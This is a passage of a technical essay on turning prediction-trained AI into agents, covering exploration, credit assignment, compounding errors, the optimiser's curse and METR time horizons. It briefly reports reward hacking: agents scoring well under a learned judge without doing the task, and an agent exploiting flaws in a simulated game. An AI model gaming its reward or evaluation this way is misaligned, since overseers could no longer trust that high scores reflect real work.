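Choosing scientific experiments would be a more realistic test of exploration. Each experiment takes money or computing power, its result is uncertain, and no designer has guaranteed that a solution exists. In AI research, for example, each model could design the experiments and draw the conclusions while the same coding agent did all the programming, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison.

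Choosing experiments well depends heavily on forecasting their results. A researcher who can tell in advance that an experiment will fail, or that it will give the same result whichever theory is true, doesn't need to run it. Text about AI research describes many experiments and their results, so a model might acquire some of this skill just by learning to predict such text.

### How much of this comes from prediction?

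All the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from models whose developers also trained them to act, so none of them is direct evidence of what a pure predictor could do. Knowledge of the world is also not enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 had a great deal of it in the spring of 2026 and scored 0.43%.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the newest language models trained only to predict text still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a much easier test from 2019. In that test, the player infers a rule from a few examples and takes no actions. Such models therefore seem to lack part of what it takes to form a theory of something new, even when they don't need to explore. They are not a close match for Scientist AI, though, because it has an Explainer to form theories.

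Training also strongly affects how much a model explores. Rewarding completed tasks reduced exploration in the Qwen models, while rewarding discovery increased it. Reinforcement learning increased it in Gemma 2. A system trained only to predict has received neither kind of reward. If it imitates people, it will explore about as much as the people in its data did, whether or not that suits its own situation.

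The evidence for transfer comes from what models do after exploration. With the hidden rules in the prompt, leading models solved almost all of the light puzzles, and inability to plan appeared in only 2 of the 47 failed runs. On ARC-AGI-3, models generally played efficiently once they understood the game. In these small worlds, learning how the world worked was harder than acting on that knowledge. But these models had also been trained to plan, so a pure predictor might still struggle to act on what it had learned.

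A strong predictor's lack of exploration is a smaller barrier to its user than it was in 2025. A scaffold can use the predictor's own answers to estimate the value of each possible trial if there are only a few. If there are many, an existing agent could propose which to consider, much as Claude's notes helped a weaker model. It is unclear how well this combination would work. A developer could test it on ARC-AGI-3 by having a scaffold choose moves for a model trained only to predict, based on their expected information gain, and comparing the score with that of the finished agent built from the same model.

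## How does a system learn which of its actions mattered?

Exploration produces results, but a result rarely shows which action caused it. Suppose a planner sets the dam's gates every hour through a three-day storm, and the town floods in hour 70. Any earlier setting could have been the mistake, or there may have been no mistake because the storm was too big for the reservoir. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

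A forecaster doesn't have this problem, because each gauge reading corrects a particular forecast. If the forecaster predicts a river level of 3.2 metres for ten o'clock and the gauge shows 3.5, that forecast was 0.3 metres too low. Over 72 hours the forecaster gets 72 corrections, each with a direction and a size. The planner learns only that the town flooded, not what would have happened with other settings.

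### One result for a hundred choices

Suppose a planner makes 100 yes-or-no choices in each episode and then learns only whether the episode succeeded. Ninety-nine of the choices have no effect. The other one raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. By the usual standard, a test should flag a useless choice only 5% of the time and catch a real effect 80% of the time. The number of episodes needed for each setting of the choice is then

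n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94.

If the planner makes all 100 choices at random in every episode, the same 188 episodes can test all of them. But the 99 useless choices will produce about five false alarms that can't be told apart from the real effect in the results. Testing each choice at a 0.05% significance level instead of 5% makes even one false alarm unlikely, but raises the requirement to about 224 episodes per setting.

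That is still manageable, but smaller effects take many more episodes to detect. A choice that raises success from 0.49 to 0.51 needs about 9,800 episodes per setting, even at the lenient standard. Choices that matter only in combination may show no effect when tested one at a time, and 100 choices form 4,950 pairs to test. If success requires getting twenty choices right at once, a planner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and all its failures look the same.

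Theorists have studied when it helps to reward each step rather than give a single total reward at the end. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares the two. According to the summary in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the total reward can do as well, up to a factor polynomial in the horizon, if the data adequately cover what a good policy would do. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies tasks where coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon, and final results alone become insufficient.

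### How reinforcement learning spreads credit

*Policy gradient* methods make every action in an episode more likely if the result was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse:

change in policy ∝ Σₜ (R − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here R is the result, b is a baseline (the usual result), and the last term is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. Many developers of language-model agents use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the average result is the baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of 0.75, and every action in the other six gets −0.25. A useless action gets as much credit as a decisive one in the same attempt, and the two can be told apart only by averaging over many episodes. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero.

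*Temporal-difference learning* turns much of the problem into prediction. The system learns a value V(s), which forecasts the final result from state s, and uses each new forecast to correct the one before it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where α sets the size of the correction. If the forecast chance of a dry town rises from 60% to 75% within an hour, the planner can learn from that hour before the storm ends. Some of the rise may have come from the rain easing, however. The credit that belongs to the action is its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected result after taking action a, and V(s) is the average over the actions the policy might have taken.

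The simplest version of this method is slow to update the values of early steps. The first success at the end of a 100-step episode changes only the value of the last step. The next success changes the value of the step before that, so it takes 100 successful episodes to change the value of the first step.

### What an accurate model adds

With an accurate action-conditioned model, a planner can pass values back through all 100 steps in one sweep. It can also rerun a plan with one choice changed. If the model returns probabilities of success, the planner needs only two queries per choice. These return 0.6 and 0.4 for the choice that matters and 0.5 both times for every other choice, so 200 queries assign credit for all 100 steps without any real episodes.

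A simulator that generates random episodes needs more runs, but it can use the same random numbers for both versions of the plan. If the storm unfolds identically in both, a useless choice never changes the result. Assuming the choice that matters never does harm, it turns failure into success in 20% of storms, so eight pairs of runs would reveal it with 83% probability and no false alarms. For the effect of 0.02, about 80 pairs would be enough, instead of 9,800 episodes per setting.

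In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search engine and the grader are not random, so fixing the model's random draws keeps the luck the same when a decision is changed. This cut the share of decisions that got credit in the wrong direction to 6.9%, from 21.7% with independent reruns. A small Qwen model trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO. Doubling the amount of text generated for GRPO, to more than the new method used, raised its result to 38.1%.

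Records of real storms cannot show what another gate setting would have done in the same storm. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy by taking the actual outcome and adding the difference the model predicts between the two settings.

Suppose a town floods when the river reaches 3.3 metres, and the model predicts a level of 3.2 metres with the gate closed and 2.8 with it open. The staff keep the gate closed, and the river reaches 3.9. Subtracting the predicted difference of 0.4 metres gives an estimate of 3.5 metres with the gate open, so the town would have flooded anyway. Anyone relying on the original forecast of 2.8 would have wrongly blamed the staff for the flood.

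The remedy works over short intervals when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. It fails if, for example, a worn motor opens the gate only part of the way. In simulated tests, the remedy found an action that would have reached the goal in 35% to 69% of events. A planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome did so in 14% to 23%.

This ambiguity matters more for judging a single event than for learning a policy. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Look Back* that reruns give the right credit on average under any account of the hidden luck that matches the environment's true probabilities. The choice of account affects only how noisy the credit is.

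They tested the idea on a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids obstacles. Agents trained with a world model that generated new obstacles in each rerun hit 7.9% of obstacles, compared with 3.8% when the reruns kept the real episode's obstacles. When the real game replaced the learned model but still generated new obstacles, agents hit 7.3%. The new obstacles therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than the model's inaccuracy. But the results with new obstacles varied so much across fifteen training runs that a few bad runs could explain most of the gap.

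### When the model cannot supply the credit

A rerun in a model can only assign credit for effects that the model contains. If the dam model leaves out erosion below gate two, changing that gate's setting never prevents the river bank from collapsing in the simulation, so the collapse isn't attributed to the gate. If the logs omit a common cause of an action and its outcome, a helpful action can even look harmful. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, therefore treats credit from a world model as a claim about the model. It becomes a claim about the world only after someone checks it against suitable evidence, such as real reruns from a restored state.

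Delay causes a different problem. Water released in March may be needed in August, and if the model is reliable for only two weeks, a five-month rerun mostly shows the model's accumulated errors. The planner could stop the rerun after two weeks and use an estimate of what a full reservoir is worth in March, but thirty years of logs contain only thirty Augusts on which to base that estimate.

The goal may also be hard to score. A gauge can show whether the town is dry, but deciding whether a research report is good takes judgment. If a learned model does the judging, the agent may find ways to get high scores without doing the task. *My FAULT* (2026) warns that using learned rewards for individual steps encourages this.

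### Step-level credit for language-model agents

According to Zhang's survey, language-model agents typically take between 10 and more than 100 turns per task, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Developers often train these agents with a single reward at the end of the task. Many papers in 2026 tested whether assigning credit to individual steps works better.

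Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the better-controlled comparisons. A language model acting as judge compared a successful attempt with failed ones and picked a stretch of up to four turns that might explain the difference. The training program then restored the environment to the moments just before and just after that stretch and let the agent continue eight times from each. If the success rate was higher afterwards, the actions in the stretch received the difference as extra credit. The table gives average scores on household tasks, online shopping and question answering for two sizes of Qwen model:

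| Training signal | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| Final reward only, with a matching number of extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Final reward plus a judge's score for each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Reruns from fixed points in the attempt | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Final reward plus reruns around the chosen stretch | 59.4% | 64.4% |

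The extra attempts alone did not help, so the gain came from how the training used them. Where the reruns took place also mattered, since the larger model averaged 59.7% when the program picked the stretch at random, no better than with the final reward alone. The smaller model did poorly with reruns from fixed points, which shows that finer credit can also do harm.

What follows a step is a noisy measure of how much that step mattered, because it also depends on later actions and on chance (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *AdaStep*). One way to estimate how much each step mattered with little computation is to compare attempts in which the system reached the same situation but then acted differently. *A²TGPO* (2026) found that this added little in search tasks, where it is hard to tell whether two situations are the same.

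Combining both kinds of credit seems to work best. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, the household text game described earlier. The model succeeded in 85.9% of tasks with credit from the final result alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Giving step credit more weight where the agent's response was more surprising raised this to 96.9%. Shuffling the same weights among the steps lowered it to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got the extra weight. These comparisons used very few training runs.

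Language models often fail to identify where an attempt went wrong when they can only read its record. In tests reported in *DeFA* (2026), models that went through such records step by step named the decisive error in only 22% to 27% of cases, and came within three steps of it in about 60%. Researchers can create failures where the decisive error is known by inserting it themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failed attempts, each made by inserting one error into a successful attempt and keeping the altered version only if it failed.

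### A predictor as the source of credit

Weak judgements can still be useful in training, because random errors cancel out over thousands of steps. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took step credit from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They asked it whether each step of an attempt had made progress towards completing the task. They did not train Jev, but they did tell it whether the attempt had succeeded. They standardised its answers and added them to the GRPO credit of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen agent.

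The agent's success on ALFWorld rose from 66.3% to 90.0%, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 59.1% to 72.2%. The predictor's help was most obvious in the first round of training, when all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld household tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. The final results on those tasks gave no information about which steps were useful, but the predictor's answers still distinguished useful steps, such as opening the fridge, from useless ones, such as walking in circles.

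Some of the gain probably comes from faster learning. In the study of mixed credit, the same base model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld using only the final result, with up to 300 training updates instead of 150. The two set-ups also differed in other ways.

The experiment is good evidence for the strong claim that a good world model turns credit assignment into inference. In theory, the claim is correct under demanding conditions. An advantage is the difference between two predictions, so an accurate interventional model, a fixed policy and a scorable goal determine it completely. Calculating it may take a lot of computation but no further experience.

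Fan and colleagues helped their predictor by listing what counts as a useful step in the question for ALFWorld, and nobody outside the company knows what data Jev learned from. The predictor also judged progress directly, without calculating how each step changed the chance of success. When they replaced it with a simple rule that rewarded any valid, non-repeated step that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for an agent with no step credit and 72.1% with the predictor.

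In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the predictor gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Training on these scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying something. The scores were reasonable for the purchases the agent was making, but a better agent would buy the right product. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. Even when credit is exact, it depends on the current policy, so a system has to infer it again as the policy improves.

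### Credit in one storm and skill in the next

A planner can assign credit within one plan without learning anything lasting. If its simulations show that opening gate two at six o'clock will save the town, it opens the gate, but it has to repeat the whole calculation when the next storm comes.

A lasting skill needs a rule that carries over to new cases, but a single storm is consistent with many rules. The right rule might be to open the gate at six o'clock, six hours before the peak, or whenever the soil is wet. To tell these apart, the system has to assign credit across many different storms and store the result, for example in a written memory. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests alternative actions at the same decision point and saves the comparisons that pass its checks, along with the conditions in which they apply.

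The other place is the policy itself. Fan and colleagues' agent trained for 150 rounds of 128 attempts, or 19,200 in all. Afterwards it no longer needed the predictor, and it succeeded in 92.9% of tasks in rooms it had never seen, compared with 63.7% for the agent trained on final results alone. The agent still needed practice, but the predictor made that practice far more productive. With a good enough simulator, the agent could practice inside the simulator instead.

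If Scientist AI's Predictor acquired skills in this way, the safety argument described earlier would no longer apply to it. A developer could instead use the Predictor's answers to train a separate policy, but that policy would learn to pursue a goal.

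## Do small prediction errors ruin long plans?

A controller that has learned which actions matter still has to get a long series of them right. A common argument for the sceptical claim is that small errors compound, so a predictor that is almost always right about the next hour will fail over a month. This argument conflates several effects. Steps can fail by chance, an early mistake can lead to situations where more mistakes are likely, and a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one that its model overrates. These effects grow at different rates as the plan gets longer, and they have different remedies.

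### Chance failures over many steps

If a plan of n steps needs every step to succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks slight on an accuracy test, but it makes the achievable plan ten times as long.

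The formula assumes that a plan can't recover from any failure. Suppose instead that each step has a 1% chance of knocking the plan off course, and that each step taken off course has a 20% chance of bringing it back. The share of time the plan is on course then settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, instead of falling towards zero. The dam's staff can lower a gate that was slightly too high for an hour, but they can't undo a flood. The chance of recovery can matter as much as the error rate.

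### How a clone drifts

One mistake often makes others more likely. Suppose a behaviour clone of the dam's operators sets the gates wrongly in 1% of the situations found in the logs. One wrong setting may bring the reservoir to a level that isn't in the logs, where the 1% figure doesn't apply and the clone may get every later setting wrong too.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the worst case in 2010. Let a storm last H hours, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each hour. Until its first mistake, the clone sees only situations that the operators also faced, so the chance that its first mistake comes in any particular hour is at most its error rate ε. After a mistake in hour t, it loses at most the reward for that hour and all the remaining ones, H − t + 1 points. Adding this up over all hours gives

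loss ≤ ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2.

For a 72-hour storm and an error rate of 1%, the loss is at most 26 of 72 points. For a storm twice as long, it is at most 104 of 144. If each mistake lost one point and had no further effect, the loss over 72 hours would be 0.7 points. The limit grows with the square of the storm's length because a longer storm gives more chances to go wrong and more to lose each time. The square in the simulation lemma arises the same way.

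*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that this worst case can arise in an environment with only three states. The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the clone acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. The error rate ε is then measured on situations the clone itself creates. If one wrong action loses at most μ points when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most μεH. With μ = 3, that is 2.2 points in the 72-hour storm. But the clone has to run the gates while it is still learning, and if a single wrong setting can destroy the town, μ is as large as the whole reward and the bound again grows with H².

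### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues prove that a clone can often avoid the square without any help from an expert. The older analysis first limits the clone's error per hour and then multiplies by the number of hours. Suppose training chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the operators' own, using records of 1,000 storms. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the error per hour is

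log(1,000,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.4%.

Multiplying by 72 hours gives a possible loss of 99% of the reward, so the guarantee is worthless.

Each half of that analysis is as tight as it can be, but their worst cases don't normally occur together. If a clone made mistakes in 1.4% of hours, spread evenly, it would go wrong in about 63% of storms. These failures would show up many times in the records of 1,000 storms, so training would rule out that policy. A policy with this average error can get through training only if its mistakes are concentrated in a few rare storms. If it goes wrong throughout 1.4% of storms and does well in the rest, it loses only 1.4% of the reward.

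The proof uses the standard training penalty, −log π(a | h). Added up over a storm, this penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone copies every one of the operators' actions. Training therefore limits the chance that the clone departs from the operators at any point in the storm. If it never departs, it loses nothing. If it does, it can lose at most the total reward R. Up to a constant factor,

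loss ≤ R · log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded storms. If R grows with the length of the storm, so does the loss, but the share lost stays the same.

The result has several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert's.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. With experts who randomise, the square is unavoidable in general, although it disappears under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.
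- The same policy must serve at every step. If the clone learns a separate rule for each hour, each rule has fewer examples to learn from, and the square returns.

The guarantee doesn't cover a clone of the dam's operators, because their choices depended on telephone calls that the logs omit.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified text-generation experiments, the shortfall was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear. They still think clones probably drift in practice and that theorists' assumptions are too coarse to explain why. The length of a task alone is therefore not enough reason to expect an imitator to fail, but missing information or an inadequate network may be.

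### Errors in simulated futures

A world model can drift too, because a long simulation uses each forecast as the starting point for the next. How much harm this does depends on the environment. Suppose a river model adds a new error of 1 cm each hour. If high water drains faster, so that existing errors shrink by 5% an hour, the total error never exceeds 20 cm. If existing errors grow by 5% an hour instead, the total passes 6 metres within 72 hours.

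Training often makes drift worse. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, point out that models usually learn from single steps that start from a true state, so they never learn to continue from a state that contains their own errors. Scoring several steps together does not fix this by itself if each step still starts from a true state. The paper shows that when only the last layer of the network is learning, this is equivalent to single-step training.

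They therefore also trained models on their own simulated futures, using a score that gives less weight to outliers. Across 18 simulated systems and data from an unstable robot, training over several steps with this score improved both long-range forecasts and their uncertainty estimates. They did not test whether a planner would do better with the improved models.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

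Even errors that cancel out on average can mislead a planner. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly zero, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model has no bias, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the average of that estimate is

∫ x · 100 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.5.

Here φ(x) is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of an error below x. The planner expects 2.5 points and gets none. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

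In this example the choice does no harm, because the other plans are worthless too. But suppose there is one more plan, which the model correctly values at 2. The chance that at least one of the worthless plans looks better is 1 − Φ(2)¹⁰⁰, or 90%, so the planner will usually reject the only good plan.

With a million plans instead of 100, the highest estimate averages 4.9. If the dam has five gate settings, there are 5ᴴ plans, and the highest estimate grows roughly with the square root of H. This is much slower than the growth from drift, but the calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and the same size for every plan. A learned model can be very wrong about unfamiliar states, and a planner that searches widely is likely to find those states.

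In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to simulate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. When the simulation had very little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps, close to the maximum of 2,100. In the real game, it survived for an average of 193 steps, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

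The agent had found movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and others that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber then added randomness to the simulation, which made these tricks unreliable. With the best amount of randomness, the agent survived 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the simulated game became too hard to learn from, and survival in the real game fell to 753 steps.

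### Remedies and their limits

A planner can limit drift by *replanning*. It makes a plan for all 72 hours, carries out the first hour, reads the gauges and plans again. If the model was wrong about the river level at eight o'clock, the new reading corrects the error. But the planner still needs a forecast for hour 70 to choose well in hour 1, and it can't recover water it has already released. Replanning also repeats the selection problem. If the model wrongly predicts that opening gate three protects the town, the planner will tend to choose that gate each time it replans.

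*Short rollouts* limit drift by stopping each simulation after a few steps and starting the next one from a state that actually occurred. Wang and colleagues list this among the standard ways to control a model's bias. Because each simulation stops early, the planner needs a separate estimate of the final state's value, as it did when assigning credit for delayed effects.

Another approach penalises *disagreement between models*. The engineer trains several models and subtracts a measure of the spread in their scores from each plan's average score. Suppose five models score one plan at 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11 points, and another at 0, 5, 10, 30 and 30. The second has the higher average, 15 against 10, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first with 9.1 and the second with 2.4.

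The penalty for disagreement catches errors only where the models' predictions differ. All five models could have learned from the dam's logs that closed gates are safer, and the penalty would then miss their shared mistake. The penalty also counts against opening the diversion tunnel, because nobody has tried it and the models' predictions about it differ. It therefore discourages the one trial that would show which predictions are right.

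*Error detection and repair* can make long plans much more reliable. If each step fails 1% of the time, and a check catches 90% of failures early enough to redo the step, about 0.1% of steps still fail. The chance of completing 100 steps successfully then rises from 37% to 90%. This works well in software because programmers can run tests and restore old files. It helps less when the check misses the same errors as the system it is checking, or when an error is discovered only after it has caused serious damage, such as a flood.

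### What a calibrated posterior adds

Scientist AI is meant to have a well-calibrated posterior over theories, which would give it some protection against the optimiser's curse. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 3.5 points, but the plan it belongs to is worth only 1.8 on average. A Bayesian system with the correct prior halves every estimate, because half of the variation in the estimates is error. Its estimate for the chosen plan therefore matches the plan's true value on average.

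Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking of these plans, but it matters when the planner compares them with an option whose value is more certain. If a plan known to be worth exactly 2 is also available, a planner that uses the raw estimates almost never picks it, while the Bayesian planner picks it about four times in five.

This protection doesn't weaken as the number of plans grows. If D is the data and mᵢ is the posterior average for the value Vᵢ of plan i, then

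E[Vᵢ | D] = mᵢ

for every plan, including whichever has the highest mᵢ. Choosing that plan uses no information beyond D, so the choice adds no bias.

The equation holds only if the prior is correct and the calculation is exact. Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the approximation has errors that the posterior doesn't account for. A planner that searches for high scores will tend to find these errors. Calibration therefore removes the part of the curse that comes from uncertainty in the posterior, but not the part that comes from flaws in the network.

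### Errors that breed errors in language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests how long language models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt lists words with a number for each. In every turn, the model looks up certain words and adds their numbers to a running total. The turns are equally hard, so if failures were independent, accuracy per turn would stay the same.

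Instead it fell, partly because the text kept getting longer, which caused larger models less trouble. To find out what else caused the decline, the experimenters put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

A plausible reason is that these models learned to predict text. A document full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them, so a good text predictor may continue with another. A better text predictor would not necessarily make fewer mistakes. A model of facts should in principle avoid this problem, since earlier mistakes don't change the correct sum.

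Errors in the record did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering. These models had also had additional training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning or the training was responsible.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of each task. For this, METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

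log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which p is one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and says nothing about how long the agent works on them.

By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In March, Cotra (2026) gave figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons doubled every 197 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

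The formula pⁿ describes GPT-5's results on these tasks poorly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been independent slips at a constant rate, it would have succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts at tasks of this length. All six attempts would then have had the same result on at most 7% of the tasks, instead of about two thirds. Many of its failures must therefore have come from something in the task that it consistently couldn't do, and retrying would not have helped.

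### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

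The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January version had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. METR's tasks were also becoming too easy to separate the best models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

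A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

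METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

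That gap matters for any claim about long plans. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so an agent can often test its work and correct it. In a June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

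Real work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from inside two AI companies, both at 80% success. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little because the METR-style horizons are extrapolations from other benchmark scores, not METR measurements. But METR's description of its tasks gives reason to expect a gap in this direction.

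### What made the horizons longer?

Better prediction, better error correction and training as an agent could each have produced this growth. If failures are independent, halving the failure rate per step doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, so a steady fall in the failure rate would look the same on METR's chart whatever caused it.

There is some direct evidence that newer models are better at correcting their mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the failed attempts it examined, more than a third of failures by a version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason.

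Reinforcement learning probably explains part of that improvement. According to Newsroom America, it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm. The uneven results in METR's latest update fit this explanation. Improved error correction could also explain them, because agents can fix mistakes more easily in work they can check.

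Scaffolds, the software around a model, also contributed. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds for programming. These scaffolds run tests and return the results to the model, which helps it find and repair mistakes without changing its predictions.

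Learning to predict text must have contributed to the growth in horizons, because horizons were already growing before developers trained models extensively for agent work. The first models in METR's series, such as GPT-2 from 2019, had learned only to predict text. Growth has been faster since 2023, as agent training became common, but models also became larger and learned from more data in those years. Separating the causes would require measuring the same model before and after agent training, with the same scaffold.

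## How much further training turns a strong predictor into a competent agent?

Researchers in games and robotics come closest to measuring how much further training a predictor needs to become a competent agent. They often train a model on passive video first, then on recorded actions or through practice, so we can compare how much training each stage took and what it achieved.

### Learning Minecraft from video

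In the building game Minecraft, an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to obtain a diamond. Plenty of online videos show people playing, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. To fill in the missing keys, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid people to play while software logged their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one moment to the next. This is easier than choosing an action, because the model also has the video of what happened afterwards. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Baker and colleagues used it to label 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a behaviour clone on the labelled video.

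The labels were cheap, because in a smaller test the clones stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model had trained on about 100 hours of logged play, which cost around $2,000. But the clone played badly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the paid players made 5.44.

Baker and colleagues then trained a version of the clone further, first on videos of the early game and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and ran for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 200,000 hours of play. The trained model found diamonds in almost 20% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%.

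The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when it started from a random network. Even a player already facing a tree must attack 60 times in a row to collect one log. A policy that attacks at random half the time does this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from.

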